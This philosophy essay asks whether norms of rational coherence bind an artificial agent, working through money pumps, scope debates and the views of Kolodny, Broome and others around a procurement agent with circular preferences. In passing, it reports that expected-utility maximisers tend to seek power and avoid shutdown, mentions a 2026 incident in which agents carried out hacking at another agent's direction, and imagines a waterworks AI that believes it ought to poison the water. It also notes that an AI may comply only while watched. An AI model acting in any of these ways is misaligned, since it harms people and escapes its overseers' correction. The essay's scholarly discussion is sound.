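# Why Norms of Rational Coherence Would Bind an Artificial Agent

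## The norms of coherence and what it means for them to bind

Norms of rational coherence are standards for how an agent's beliefs, preferences and intentions fit together, whatever their content. Someone who believes that a shop closes for the night at five and is still open at six violates one of these norms, and we can tell this without checking the shop's hours. Decision theory, the study of choice among options whose results may be uncertain, adds norms for preference. On the standard version, a rational agent ranks its options consistently and picks the one with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern axioms in the 1940s, and economists and philosophers have argued ever since about whether people obey the axioms and whether they ought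 to.

Researchers worried about advanced AI took up the theory in the late 2000s because its axioms seemed to predict what a very capable machine would be like, regardless of how it was built. A separate question is whether an artificial agent whose preferences do not fit together has any reason to fix them. A norm has *normative authority* over an agent when the agent has a real reason to comply, beyond the fact that the norm exists. Many norms lack this authority. Victorian etiquette, for example, had rules about gloves, and a person can break all of them today without going against any reason. It is harder than it looks to say whether the norms of coherence have authority over a machine.

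### A buying agent that goes in circles

Suppose an AI system buys packaging for a firm, and three suppliers offer contracts A, B and C. The system compares any two contracts on price, delivery and warranty, and prefers the one that is better on at least two of these. The contracts rank as follows.

| Contract | Price | Delivery | Warranty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
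| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

A buying agent compares three options on price, warranty and delivery. A beats B on price and warranty, B beats C on price and delivery, and C beats A on delivery and warranty. So the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a cycle even though each comparison is defensible.

The buying agent is an agent under the philosopher Christian List's definition, which Fourie (2026) reports in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. On this definition, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings on the basis of both. The buying agent keeps records of prices and delivery times, has a ranking of sorts, and can sign. The definition doesn't require consciousness or feeling. Nor does a preference, which is a stable disposition to choose one thing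 over another. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *AI Revealed Preferences* so that they can study the choices of language models without first deciding whether the models feel anything.

This definition is minimal, and some philosophers reject it. Enactivists, who ground agency in the biological organisation of living things, require that an agent mark out its own boundaries and that its norms arise from its own conditions of existence. Fourie notes that two enactivists conclude that current language models are not agents. The minimal definition is useful here because it leaves open the point in dispute, which is whether a thing with preferences in this sense has any reasons.

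### The axioms and the theorem

Decision theorists start from weak preference. An agent weakly prefers X to Y when it ranks X at least as high as Y. If it also ranks Y at least as high as X, it is indifferent between them. Otherwise, it strictly prefers X to Y.

*Transitivity* requires an agent that weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z to weakly prefer X to Z. The buying agent breaks this axiom because it prefers A to B and B to C but ranks C above A. *Acyclicity* is weaker and forbids only circles of strict preference. The buying agent breaks that too, but a system that ignores price differences under £5 would satisfy acyclicity and still fail transitivity. Offered the same boxes at £100, £104 and £108, it would be indifferent between the first price and the second, and between the second and the third, but would strictly prefer £100 to £108. Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence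 theorems* that Steve Omohundro mistook acyclicity for transitivity in an influential early paper on AI and rationality, published in 2007.

*Completeness* requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent that has to choose can still violate this requirement, because it may choose arbitrarily between options it hasn't ranked. Thornley gives a test for telling indifference from a missing ranking. Suppose the buying agent has no preference between a cheap contract and one that keeps an old local supplier in business, and the price of the cheap contract then falls by a pound. If the agent was indifferent, it will now prefer the cheap contract. If it still has no preference, it was never indifferent. It has a *preferential gap*, and its preferences are incomplete. The buying agent has no gaps among A, B and C, so its only problem there is how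 it orders them.

The other two axioms concern lotteries, options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. Under *independence*, an agent that strictly prefers X to Y also prefers a 90 per cent chance of X to a 90 per cent chance of Y when the remaining 10 per cent brings the same outcome Z in both cases. The same holds for any other probability of Z below 100 per cent. So a one-in-ten risk that the order falls through should not reverse a preference between two suppliers if the risk is the same with both. *Continuity* rules out preferences of unlimited strength. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse. A buyer violates continuity if it always takes a dull contract over a splendid one that carries any risk of the supplier's collapse, however small.

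Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if some function u gives each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, writes the condition this way, for any lotteries L and M:

L ≽ M  if and only if  Σ L(ω)·u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)·u(ω)

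L ≽ M means that the agent weakly prefers L to M, L(ω) is the probability that L yields the outcome ω, and each sum runs over all outcomes. The preferences determine the utilities except for the choice of a zero and a unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

A repaired buying agent prefers A to B and B to C, and no longer prefers C to A. We can find its utilities by setting u(A) to 1 and u(C) to 0, then offering it a choice between B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The agent takes the gamble when p is high and B when p is low, and the utility of B is the value of p at which it is indifferent. If that value is 0.6, then a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of C has an expected utility of 0.7, and the agent prefers it to B. No such numbers exist for the original buying agent, because they would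 have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) larger than itself.

The theorem identifies which preferences a utility function can represent. As Thornley stresses, it does not concern loss or exploitation. It also contains no claim about what preferences an agent ought to have.

Norms of coherence extend beyond preference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) lists circular preferences alongside incoherent beliefs and intentions. *Consistency of belief* forbids beliefs that cannot all be true. The buying agent would break this norm if it believed that C's supplier never delivers on a Wednesday, that the next order will come from C's supplier, and that the next order will arrive on a Wednesday. A similar norm applies to degrees of belief, so an agent that is 60 per cent confident that a delivery will be late and 41 per cent confident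 that it won't be is slightly incoherent. *Means-end coherence* links belief to intention. The buying agent would violate it by intending to sign B, believing that it must run a credit check to do so, and not intending to run one.

It is disputed whether rational beliefs must always be consistent. A buyer may believe each of a thousand delivery estimates and also sensibly believe that at least one of them is wrong. These beliefs cannot all be true, but it would be odd to call the buyer irrational for holding them.

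All these norms belong to *structural rationality*, which requires an agent's attitudes to fit together, whereas *substantive rationality* requires good reasons to support them. A buying agent that preferred worse contracts to better ones, and always signed the worst, could be fully coherent and still be useless. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, argue that structural rationality is not responsiveness to reasons of any kind. If they are right, showing that an agent is incoherent does not by itself show that it is ignoring a reason. The norm against circular preferences also doesn't determine which of the buying agent's three preferences is at fault, since dropping any one of them would break the circle, though it is contested whether all coherence norms leave that sort of freedom.

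### Prediction, evaluation and authority

Writers on coherent machines often conflate three claims that need separate arguments: that advanced AI systems will be coherent (a *prediction*), that incoherence in such a system is a defect (an *evaluation*), and that an incoherent system has a reason to become coherent (a claim of *authority*). Thornley notes that writers who argue that violating an axiom leads to loss draw different conclusions in different fields. Outside AI safety, they usually conclude that rationality requires the axiom, while inside AI safety they usually conclude that sufficiently advanced agents will satisfy it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also separates both the requirement of rationality and the prediction from the decision to make coherence a design target.

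The prediction is empirical, and so far it has mixed support. Levine describes a mechanism that favours it, in which an agent with intransitive preferences pays for a series of trades that returns it to its original holdings with less money, so competition may eliminate such agents. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) allows for some pressure of this sort but denies that advanced systems must therefore be coherent. Wang and colleagues offered 20 language models pairs of tasks, set them to work on whichever they chose, and estimated how often their preferences among three random options were circular. Circular preferences were rarer in more capable models. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and found that they complied better when they reasoned before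 answering.

Models do less well on finer tests. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) put 16 model configurations through 100 ladders of seven graded options each. A statistical test found an ordered trend in 77.2 per cent of the comparisons, but preferences strictly followed the order of the options in only 59.5 per cent on average, and in 80.1 per cent for the best configuration. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses "incoherence" to mean the share of a model's error that is scattered rather than systematic. On easy questions that share falls as models grow. On the hardest it stays level or rises, though the trend is noisy. These results don't contradict the finding about circular preferences, because scattered errors are a different failing, but they do make it unwise to equate greater capability with greater coherence.

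Even if the prediction is entirely correct, it doesn't follow that the norms have authority. Suppose the firm runs many copies of the buying agent with small variations and deletes the ones that waste money, until every surviving copy ranks A above B and B above C. This selection explains why the surviving copies are coherent, but it doesn't give any of them a reason to be coherent.

The evaluation can hold even if the prediction fails. Suppose nobody ever offers the buying agent the trades that would exploit its circular preferences, no pressure builds up, and it buys boxes for ten years with those preferences intact. Something is still wrong with it as a buyer. When all three contracts are available, its preferences don't determine which one to sign, because whichever it picks, it prefers another.

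A standard can also apply to something without giving it a reason to comply. A clock that loses ten minutes a day is defective, but it has no reason to keep better time. This is easy to overlook with people, because calling someone irrational is a criticism, and the criticism seems to imply that they ought to do better. Calling a machine irrational seems to imply this less strongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long, unresolved argument over whether the implication is correct even for people.

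A norm of coherence can have authority over an agent even if we can't predict that the agent will follow it. If the buying agent has a reason to give up its circular preferences, it has that reason whether or not it ever acts on it, as smokers have a reason to stop. The reason might also be slight. An argument that an agent has some reason to be coherent does not show that coherence outweighs everything else, which is a much stronger claim.

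### The maker's reasons and the agent's

The firm has a reason to get rid of the circle, since it pays for the boxes. But that is a reason for the firm to repair the buying agent, just as a leaking van gives its owner a reason to call a mechanic. It gives the agent itself a reason only if we add a further premise, for instance that the agent has the firm's interests among its own ends.

The question of whether coherence norms have authority over an artificial agent arises only if the agent itself has goals. If it has none, all the relevant reasons belong to its operator. Levine describes an old reflex to say that software has no goals and that the goal belongs solely to the human operator. Levine accepts this for calculators and compilers but thinks it increasingly unhelpful for AI agents, citing a hacking incident of July 2026 in which hundreds of agents pursued a goal that another AI agent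 had given them. Even if such agents do have goals, the question of authority remains open, because a disposition to choose A over B does not obviously generate reasons.

Makers' reasons do not always favour coherence. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives two reasons to build systems without a single coherent ranking of everything. The first is faithfulness. Where people have not settled how to trade one value against another, a system with complete preferences may steer them towards outcomes they have not yet decided they want. The second is safety, because for a wide range of utility functions an agent that maximises expected utility tends to seek power and avoid shutdown. The firm might therefore want its buying agent to leave the cheap contract and the local supplier unranked and hand the decision to a manager. If the norm of completeness had authority over that agent in its own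 right, the agent would have a reason to rank the two options against the firm's wishes.

### Conforming to a norm and being guided by it

An agent conforms to a norm when its attitudes or conduct fit the norm. The norm guides the agent when the norm itself helps explain that fit. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, illustrates the difference with a courtroom example. A recording and a witness may both provide the same true statement that the defendant was at the scene. The court can check the recording for accuracy, but only the witness has an obligation to keep or break.

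Suppose an engineer gives the buying agent a fixed list that ranks A first, B second, and C third. The agent now conforms to transitivity, but it would have followed circular preferences in the same way if the engineer had entered those instead. An agent guided by the norm would notice the circle, treat it as a mistake, and revise a preference for that reason.

Good behaviour alone does not reveal whether an agent complies with a norm for the norm's sake or because someone might catch it breaking the norm. *Norms at a Price* (2026) makes this point about AI systems and argues that the difference matters most in unsupervised operation, where nobody can certify compliance. Coherence may be somewhat easier to test, since a tester can give the agent a new circle and watch what it does, although the agent could have learned to repair circles by rote.

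Sarma goes further and denies that language models trained on human feedback can be guided by norms at all. Sarma argues that guidance requires limits that nothing can outweigh and the ability to stop when one of them is threatened, whereas training on feedback combines every value into a single score for the system to maximise. The argument depends on the doubtful premise that maximising an objective determines everything such a system does. As Levine points out, a system trained on a reward often does not adopt that reward as its goal. The demand for inviolable limits also fits a witness's duty of truthfulness better than it fits transitivity. A buyer could be guided by transitivity and still leave a small circle of preferences uncorrected when correcting it would cost more than the boxes.

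Some philosophers hold that a norm has authority over an agent only if it can guide that agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Niko Kolodny holds that requirements of rationality can guide an agent, and so possibly give it reasons, only if they govern processes, such as revising a belief, rather than the states that result. On a view like that, a buying agent that can only conform to the requirements is in the same position as the clock.

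The authority of these norms might come from several sources. Coherence might be a reason in itself, needing no further justification. Incoherence might make the agent lose things it values, as in a *money pump*, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. Coherence might be part of what it is to be an agent, or something that an agent's own values commit it to. Or the authority might rest on feelings such as approval and sympathy, on the needs of cooperation, or on terms that the parties could not reasonably reject. Each of these assumes something about the agent that an artificial agent that buys cardboard boxes may lack.

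## Whether there is always a reason to be coherent

The most direct answer to the question of authority is that coherence has authority of its own. On this view, the buying agent has a reason to give up its circular preferences simply because they are irrational, even if they never cost the firm any money. Philosophers have disputed this since the late 1990s, and much of the dispute depends on where the words "rationality requires" go in a sentence.

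### Wide and narrow scope

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with Ava, an environmental activist who believes that she ought to extinguish all human life. Suppose instead that Ava is an AI system that runs a city's waterworks, and that a fault in its training has led it to believe that it ought to poison the water supply. It does not yet intend to. Philosophers call it *akrasia* when an agent believes that it ought to do something but doesn't intend to do it, and most of them consider this incoherent. The norm against akrasia, the *enkratic requirement*, has two versions. Let B stand for "Ava believes that it ought to poison the water", I for "Ava intends to poison the water", and R(…) for "rationality requires that …".

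Narrow scope: B → R(I)

Wide scope: R(B → I)

On the narrow version, Ava can comply only by forming the intention. On the wide version, it can form the intention or give up the belief, because the requirement forbids only having the belief without the intention.

The versions also differ in what follows from them. The narrow version, together with the fact that Ava has the belief, logically entails that rationality requires her to intend to poison the water. The wide version doesn't entail this without an extra principle, *factual detachment*: if p is true, and rationality requires that if p then q, then rationality requires q. An example shows why most philosophers reject this principle. A shop requires that if a customer keeps a coat, she pays for it. A customer with a coat in her bag can comply by putting it back on the rail, so it doesn't follow that the shop requires her to pay.

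Circular preferences are a problem for the narrow reading, independently of any claim about reasons. A narrow version of transitivity would require any agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z to prefer X to Z. The buying agent prefers A to B and B to C, so it must prefer A to C. It prefers B to C and C to A, so it must prefer B to A. It prefers C to A and A to B, so it must prefer C to B. An agent that obeyed all three demands would prefer A to C, C to B and B to A, which is the same circle in reverse. On the wide reading, the agent only has to break the circle somewhere.

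### Reasons from nowhere

If the narrow reading is correct and there is always a reason to do what rationality requires, then Ava gains a reason to intend to poison the water merely by holding a false belief. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*, and almost all of them regard it as unacceptable.

The same thing happens with goals. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia adapts from Stephen Darwall, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver. If means-end coherence created reasons in the narrow way, that intention and belief would give Jo a reason to intend to use the cleaver. It happens with beliefs too. The philosopher John Broome points out that every proposition entails itself, so if believing something gave one a reason to believe whatever it entails, every belief would justify itself.

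Bootstrapping is already a problem for people, who can't choose most of their beliefs. It is a bigger problem for machines, because if bootstrapping worked, an engineer could give a machine a reason to do anything by writing the right belief into it.

Broome and others take this as a strong argument for wide scope. If rationality requires only that Ava not combine the belief with the lack of an intention, then Ava's reason to be rational is a reason to avoid that combination, which Ava can do by dropping the belief. But the wide reading may not stop the bootstrapping. Joseph Raz argued in 2005 that a reason to do something is also a reason to take any step that helps to do it. Forming the murderous intention would stop Ava from being akratic, so if Raz is right, Ava has some reason to form it. Several philosophers reject Raz's principle in its general form.

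Kieran Setiya's version of the argument needs only a weaker principle, that a reason to do something is a reason to take the *necessary* means to it. If Ava cannot give up its belief, forming the intention is the only way left to comply, so Ava again has the unwanted reason to form it. People rarely have beliefs they cannot give up, but a programmer can give a system one by locking a record so that the system can read it but not change it. An artificial agent is therefore more likely than a person to be in a position where the wide reading fails to rule out the unwanted reason.

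Broome rejects even the weaker principle, though Benjamin Kiesewetter has defended it. Michael Bratman instead replies that the reason to be coherent comes from the value of governing oneself and lapses when an agent cannot change the attitudes in question. Others have challenged this reply. It also has the odd consequence that norms of coherence have less authority over a machine the more rigidly an engineer fixes its attitudes.

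### Kolodny's case against a reason to be rational

Niko Kolodny's *Why Be Rational?* (2005) draws a different lesson from bootstrapping. If narrow requirements would create absurd reasons by having authority, we can keep them narrow and deny that they have authority. The paper supports this with an argument about scope, a search for the reason rationality is supposed to supply, and an explanation of why people think there is one.

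The scope argument builds on Kolodny's view that requirements of rationality govern processes of reasoning. Suppose Ava is akratic, believing that it ought to poison the water but not intending to. It can reason from the belief to the intention, but not from the lack of an intention to giving up the belief, because lacking an intention is no evidence about what one ought to do. Giving up a moral conviction merely because one is disinclined to act on it looks like rationalisation. Kolodny concludes that the enkratic requirement is narrow in scope. Ava can still drop its belief on discovering evidence against it, but it would then be responding to that evidence rather than reasoning its way out of akrasia.

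Defenders of wide scope agree that one way out of akrasia is better than the other, and they explain this with separate norms about which attitudes an agent may base on which. That seems right, because a ban on a combination of attitudes is compatible with a further ban on one bad way of escaping it. Whatever the argument shows about akrasia, it has little force against a wide requirement on circular preferences. The buying agent actually has all three preferences, and none of them is the premise from which it ought to derive the others.

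Kolodny then asks what the reason to be rational could be. One approach derives it from something else the agent has reason to want. Later writers have proposed that coherence is necessary for being an agent at all (Christine Korsgaard), for governing oneself (Bratman), for doing what is worth choosing (Ralph Wedgwood) or for being interpretable by others (Carl Mildenberger). Each proposal must show that coherence always serves the further good and that the agent always has a reason to pursue that good. Coherence is useful as a general habit, but it can still be useless in particular cases, as it seems to be for the buying agent that nobody ever exploits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, none of the proposals has clearly escaped both kinds of objection.

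The other approach is to treat the fact that an attitude completes an irrational combination as a reason against it that isn't derived from anything else. Kolodny thinks it fetishistic to care about the tidiness of one's attitudes for its own sake. He also doubts that such a reason could play a part in deliberation. People decide what to believe by looking at the evidence, and a reason to believe something because it fits with one's other beliefs resembles a bribe to believe it, since neither bears on whether it is true. The buying agent is in a similar position when it compares C with A. It should look at prices, delivery times and warranties, none of which depend on whether preferring C would complete a circle of preferences.

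This objection is weaker for preferences than for beliefs. Suspending judgment is usually the proper response when the evidence leaves a question open. But an agent that has to buy boxes must choose a supplier even if the merits don't favor one, and it can properly choose in whatever way avoids circular preferences.

If there is no reason to be rational, we still need to explain why incoherence feels like a mistake. Kolodny explains this with the *transparency account*, on which rationality requires an attitude of someone when that person believes that there are conclusive reasons for it. A smoker who believes that she has conclusive reason to quit feels that she ought to intend to quit because of the reason she thinks she has, not because of a further norm of coherence. She feels this pressure even if her belief is false. So Ava would be under pressure, from its own point of view, to poison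 the water, even though it would have no reason to do it. This is a much better verdict on Ava than the one that follows from bootstrapping.

The transparency account applies only to agents with beliefs about their reasons, and the buying agent has no such beliefs. It doesn't represent anything as a reason for preferring one contract to another, so on this account it is under no requirement to be coherent and can feel no pressure to be. A language model doing the same job might write that it has conclusive reason to prefer A. If that sentence expresses a belief, the account applies to the model, but the model has only the appearance of a reason to be coherent, which is all that people have on Kolodny's view.

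### Objections to the transparency account

Bridges (2009), in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency*, argues that the account fails in its purpose, which was to explain why rationality appears normative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the difficulty is that we also criticize other people as irrational. The smoker's beliefs about her reasons may explain why she feels at fault, but not why an onlooker, who may not share those beliefs, should find fault with her. A version of the paper titled *Kolodny on the normativity of rationality* ends by sketching an alternative on which rationality has a genuine normative role. Kolodny published a reply in the same year.

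The buying agent makes this objection stronger. An engineer who calls its preferences irrational cannot be pointing to a conflict with the agent's beliefs about its reasons, because it has no such beliefs. Kolodny could answer that the engineer is only reporting a defect, as one might report that a clock is slow. But then some of our talk of irrationality is about defects and has nothing to do with transparency, and it is hard to say how much of the rest is also about defects.

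Another objection to the transparency account is that much ordinary incoherence involves no beliefs about reasons. Someone can believe three things that can't all be true, or intend an end and neglect the means, without thinking about what the reasons support. The account fits akrasia well because akratic people act against their own beliefs about what they have reason to do, but it fits most other cases badly.

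A related proposal, the *apparent reasons account*, doesn't require beliefs about reasons. Derek Parfit, Mark Schroeder and Jonathan Way have developed versions of it. On Way's formulation, rationality requires you to do something when you would have conclusive reasons to do it if your beliefs were true. This suits artificial agents better, since the account can apply to an agent with only ordinary beliefs, such as that a supplier delivers on Tuesdays. But it also has trouble with purely formal incoherence. The buying agent's beliefs about the three contracts are all true, so the reasons it would have if they were true are the reasons it actually has, and the account adds nothing about whether its preferences may form a circle. Kiesewetter has also objected that hypothetical reasons of this kind are normative only in a technical sense and give nobody an actual reason to be rational.

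### Broome's doubts

Wide scope protects the claim that coherence has authority from one objection, but it doesn't supply an argument for the claim, as Broome readily admits. Broome (2007), in *Is rationality normative?*, distinguishes three strengths that the claim might have:

| Claim | If rationality requires you to do something, then necessarily… |
|---|---|
| Strong normativity | you ought to do it, because rationality requires it |
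| Medium normativity | the fact that rationality requires it is a reason to do it |
| Weak normativity | there is some reason to do it, perhaps a quite different one |

If holding contradictory beliefs would prevent a war, strong normativity implies that you still ought to avoid the contradiction. Medium normativity implies only that you have a reason to avoid it, which the reason to prevent the war can outweigh. Each claim in the table entails the ones below it, so Broome concentrates on weak normativity, but he finds no satisfactory argument even for that.

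One argument Broome rejects is that attitudes are themselves reasons. If you believe that it is raining, and that if it is raining the snow will melt, these beliefs might together be a sufficient reason to believe that the snow will melt. This would connect rationality with reasons, but it assumes what is in dispute, that the earlier beliefs can justify the later one at all.

Broome nonetheless remains agnostic about weak normativity, leans towards medium normativity, and finds Kolodny's arguments against the latter unconvincing. A comparison with morality gives medium normativity some support. Surely the fact that morality requires something is a reason to do it, yet it is notoriously hard to explain why, and the authority of rationality might be just as real and as hard to explain. Broome had already called the question open in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, a comment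 on Raz, and in *Rationality versus normativity* (2021) he still allows that rationality may be a source of reasons.

The comparison with morality is weaker when the agent is a machine. People who can't explain why cruelty is wrong are still certain that it is, and this certainty entitles them to go on believing it before they have an explanation. But hardly anyone is certain that a purchasing program has a reason to make its preferences coherent.

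Broome's requirements are undemanding in one respect. An artificial agent needs beliefs, intentions or preferences, but it doesn't need beliefs *about* them. Broome holds that one can reason from "it is raining" to "the snow will melt" without first noticing that one believes it is raining. So a buying agent could correct its circular preferences without any beliefs about its own mind.

Medium normativity applies only to agents with minds. According to Broome, "rational" first applied only to creatures with the faculty of reason, and we now extend it to things such as city plans. We call a city plan rational if it is organised in the way characteristic of a rational mind, but nobody thinks that a badly organised plan has a reason to reorganise itself. If the buying agent is rational or irrational only in this extended sense, even medium normativity gives it no reason to do anything. If it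 has attitudes in the full sense, medium normativity gives it a reason to break the circle, though other considerations may outweigh that reason.

### Southwood and the demand for a justification

In *Vindicating the Normativity of Rationality* (2008), Southwood argues that the search for an independent reason to be rational was a mistake. He draws on H. A. Prichard, who argued in 1912 that moral philosophers were wrong to try to answer the question "why be moral?" Showing people that morality is in their interest gives them only a prudential reason, which isn't the kind of reason that was wanted. Southwood argues that, likewise, our failure to justify rational requirements by something else should not make us doubt their authority. He thinks we can reasonably ask instead for a description of rationality that lets us understand why its requirements have authority by their nature.

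Southwood's own description appeals to the *first-personal standpoint*, which consists of an agent's beliefs, desires, hopes, fears, goals and values. Things can go well or badly relative to this standpoint, and the requirements of rationality are its demands. For example, someone who intends to read all of Dostoevsky is subject to a demand to make the decisions that would get it done. In complying with such demands, people honour their own authority as agents.

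Broome accepts most of this but doubts that it explains anything. A requirement to intend what you believe you ought to do is obviously relative to your standpoint, since it refers to your beliefs. Pointing this out does not explain why the requirement has authority.

Coons and Faraci (2010), in *First-Personal Authority and the Normativity of Rationality*, object more strongly. In their version of a famous example, Alan wants to drink a glass of fine gin and believes that the glass in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. On Southwood's account, Alan's standpoint demands that he drink it, but Alan cares about drinking gin and staying alive, and drinking petrol serves neither end. One could exclude mere factual beliefs, such as the belief about the glass, from the standpoint. It would then demand what actually serves Alan's ends, but its demands would no longer be requirements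 of rationality, because failing to do what actually serves one's ends is often just bad luck.

They also argue that Southwood's requirements are narrow in scope, which brings back the bootstrapping problem. If the requirements have authority because following them honours your standpoint, then abandoning a belief merely to restore coherence dishonours that standpoint, so you would have to keep the belief and act on it.

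Their last objection matters most for a machine. They ask why anyone's standpoint should generate real reasons, and they think the only promising answer is that people merit respect. The authority of rationality then depends on the worth of the agent, and it disappears where coherence would conflict with self-respect, as when someone's goal is to surrender their own agency.

Whether any AI system merits respect of this kind is disputed, and the buying agent is a poor candidate. It is also unclear whether things can go well or badly from the agent's own point of view. A contract with a short warranty is bad for the firm, and the agent is disposed to avoid such contracts, but that doesn't mean it is invested in the outcome. Prichard's strategy doesn't help either. If it works for morality, that is because we find it self-evident that we ought to keep our promises. John Brunero doubts that rationality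 is self-evident in this way even for people, and it seems entirely sensible to ask why a purchasing program should have transitive preferences.

### Worsnip's two kinds of rationality

Alex Worsnip's *Fitting Things Together* (2021) defends the view that structural and substantive rationality are both genuine and that neither reduces to the other. The two could make conflicting demands, but most of the conflict disappears if structural requirements have wide scope. Structural rationality then requires only that an incoherent agent restore coherence somehow, and substantive rationality can determine how. In Ava's case, the moral and factual evidence counts strongly against the belief that it ought to poison the water, so Ava should give up that belief.

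Worsnip also argues that structural rationality has authority. On his view, it gives agents reasons about how to deliberate. An agent deciding what to think or do should exclude incoherent combinations of attitudes and choose among the coherent ones. If this works, it answers Kolodny's complaint that coherence has no proper role in deliberation, because coherence limits the options and the agent then uses the evidence to choose among them. Kiesewetter and Marc-Kevin Daoust have criticised this argument.

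Such reasons would apply to an artificial agent only if it deliberated about combinations of attitudes. The buying agent, which compares contracts two at a time, never does. A planning system that drafts several complete rankings and selects one would meet this condition more easily, and on Worsnip's proposal it would have a reason to discard any circular rankings.

### Only the reasons count

Kiesewetter and Errol Lord would dispense with separate requirements of coherence. On their view, being rational is responding correctly to the reasons one has, or at least to those within one's reach. A review in *Mind* of Kiesewetter's *The Normativity of Rationality* (2017) notes that this view has the immediate benefit of trivially implying that there is always a reason to be rational. Incoherence is then a sign that someone has responded incorrectly to reasons. No body of evidence could adequately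 support both a belief and its negation, so anyone who holds both has made a mistake about the reasons for at least one of them.

Broome objects that rationality depends only on what is in an agent's mind, while responding to reasons also depends on facts outside it. Suppose you ought to insure your house, and you buy a policy without knowing that it excludes cedar-shingle roofs like yours. You have failed to do what you ought to do, but you are just as rational as you would have been with a slate roof that the policy covered.

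Lord responds by denying that rationality depends only on the mind. If a card beside your glass is marked "petrol", you possess a reason not to drink even if you never read the card. An automated buyer could be in the same position if it didn't open an attachment with the news that a supplier had gone bankrupt. Broome replies that if failing to look is irrational, it is equally irrational when the card is marked "gin", so the example doesn't show that rationality depends on anything outside the mind. That reply seems correct, but it counts against a claim about what rationality is. Someone who cares mainly about what an agent has reason to do can accept it without changing their view.

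On this view, the buying agent can be rational only if the merits of a contract are reasons for the agent and not just for the firm. Suppose they are, and that only the contracts' rankings on each criterion matter. If price matters most, the right order is A, B, C, and the preference for C over A is a mistake. If the criteria matter equally, the contracts tie, because each ranks first, second and third once, and all three preferences are mistakes. In both cases, the agent has a reason to change its preferences that doesn't depend on their being circular.

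The difficult case is when nothing settles how to weigh the criteria, so the reasons permit a preference either way between any two contracts. Each of the buying agent's preferences is then permissible on its own, but together they still form a circle. Broome and Way press the same objection with everyday examples. Suppose you are free to go to the supermarket or not, and you know that going means taking the bike. It is incoherent to intend to go, hold that belief, and not intend to take the bike, even though no single attitude is at fault. Lord answers that adopting the intention to go gives you a new reason to take the bike, but this comes close to bootstrapping. Kiesewetter answers that people who keep intentions they won't carry out are liable to waste their resources. The parallel reply for the buying agent would be that its circular preferences make it liable to waste the firm's money,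 but that holds only if someone can exploit them.

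## Arguments from avoidable loss

The buying agent is easy to exploit, at least in theory. Suppose it holds contract C and 10 credits, and a broker charges one credit to swap one contract for another. The agent prefers B to C, so it pays for that swap. It prefers A to B, so it pays again. It also prefers C to A, so it pays a third time and ends up with C again, but only 7 credits.

| Swap | Contract held | Credits left |
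|---|---|---|
| Start | C | 10 |
| C for B | B | 9 |
| B for A | A | 8 |
| A for C | C | 7 |

The agent now has the contract it started with and three credits fewer, and the broker can begin again. Apart from the circular preferences, the argument assumes only that each preference is worth at least a credit to the agent. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defends a general version of this assumption. Anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, so they must be willing to pay some amount, perhaps very small, to get it. Without this assumption, an agent could escape every pump by refusing to pay for anything.

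### An agent that looks ahead

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* runs the same sequence of trades, with pennies instead of credits, and then warns that this form of the argument has a serious flaw. The pump works only because the agent treats each offer as the last. An agent that knew the whole sequence could reason backwards from the end. At the third offer it would hold A and 8 credits, and it would pay to get C. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending up with C and 7 credits, while declining it means keeping B and 9, so the agent would decline. The first offer is then a choice between buying B for one credit and keeping C. The agent buys B, which it prefers, and stops trading, so it has not been exploited.

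Gustafsson grants all this. He also grants that a pump shows nothing about rationality unless the agent knows what offers are coming, since anyone can lose money to somebody better informed. But he describes another pump that catches agents who look ahead. Adapted to the buying agent, which again holds C, it goes like this. The broker announces three offers, and the dealing ends as soon as the agent accepts one:

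1. Pay one credit and keep C.
2. Swap C for A, free.
3. Swap C for B, free.

The agent would take B at the third offer because it prefers B to C. The second offer is therefore a choice between A and B, and the agent would take A. That makes the first offer a choice between A and C minus a credit. The agent prefers C to A by at least a credit, so it pays a credit for a contract it already owned. It could have kept C for free by declining all three offers, but it can foresee that it wouldn't decline them all. Gustafsson uses the same pattern to construct a longer series of offers that costs the agent over a million dollars.

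This version is hard to fault as an argument against circular preferences. Because the trading ends when the agent accepts an offer, the argument doesn't depend on what the agent would do after a mistake. It assumes only that the agent stays rational, and expects to, at points it can reach without making one.

### From circles to transitivity

The classic money pump argument doesn't establish transitivity, because it rules out only circles of strict preference and transitivity requires more than that. Mongin (2012) makes this point in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. The system described earlier, which ignores price differences under £5, is an example. A broker could move it from boxes at £100 to boxes at £104 and then to boxes at £108, both swaps free, and then charge it £1 to go back to the first boxes, since it does notice a difference of £8. But the system has no preference for either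 free swap and can decline them, so the broker succeeds only if it happens to accept both.

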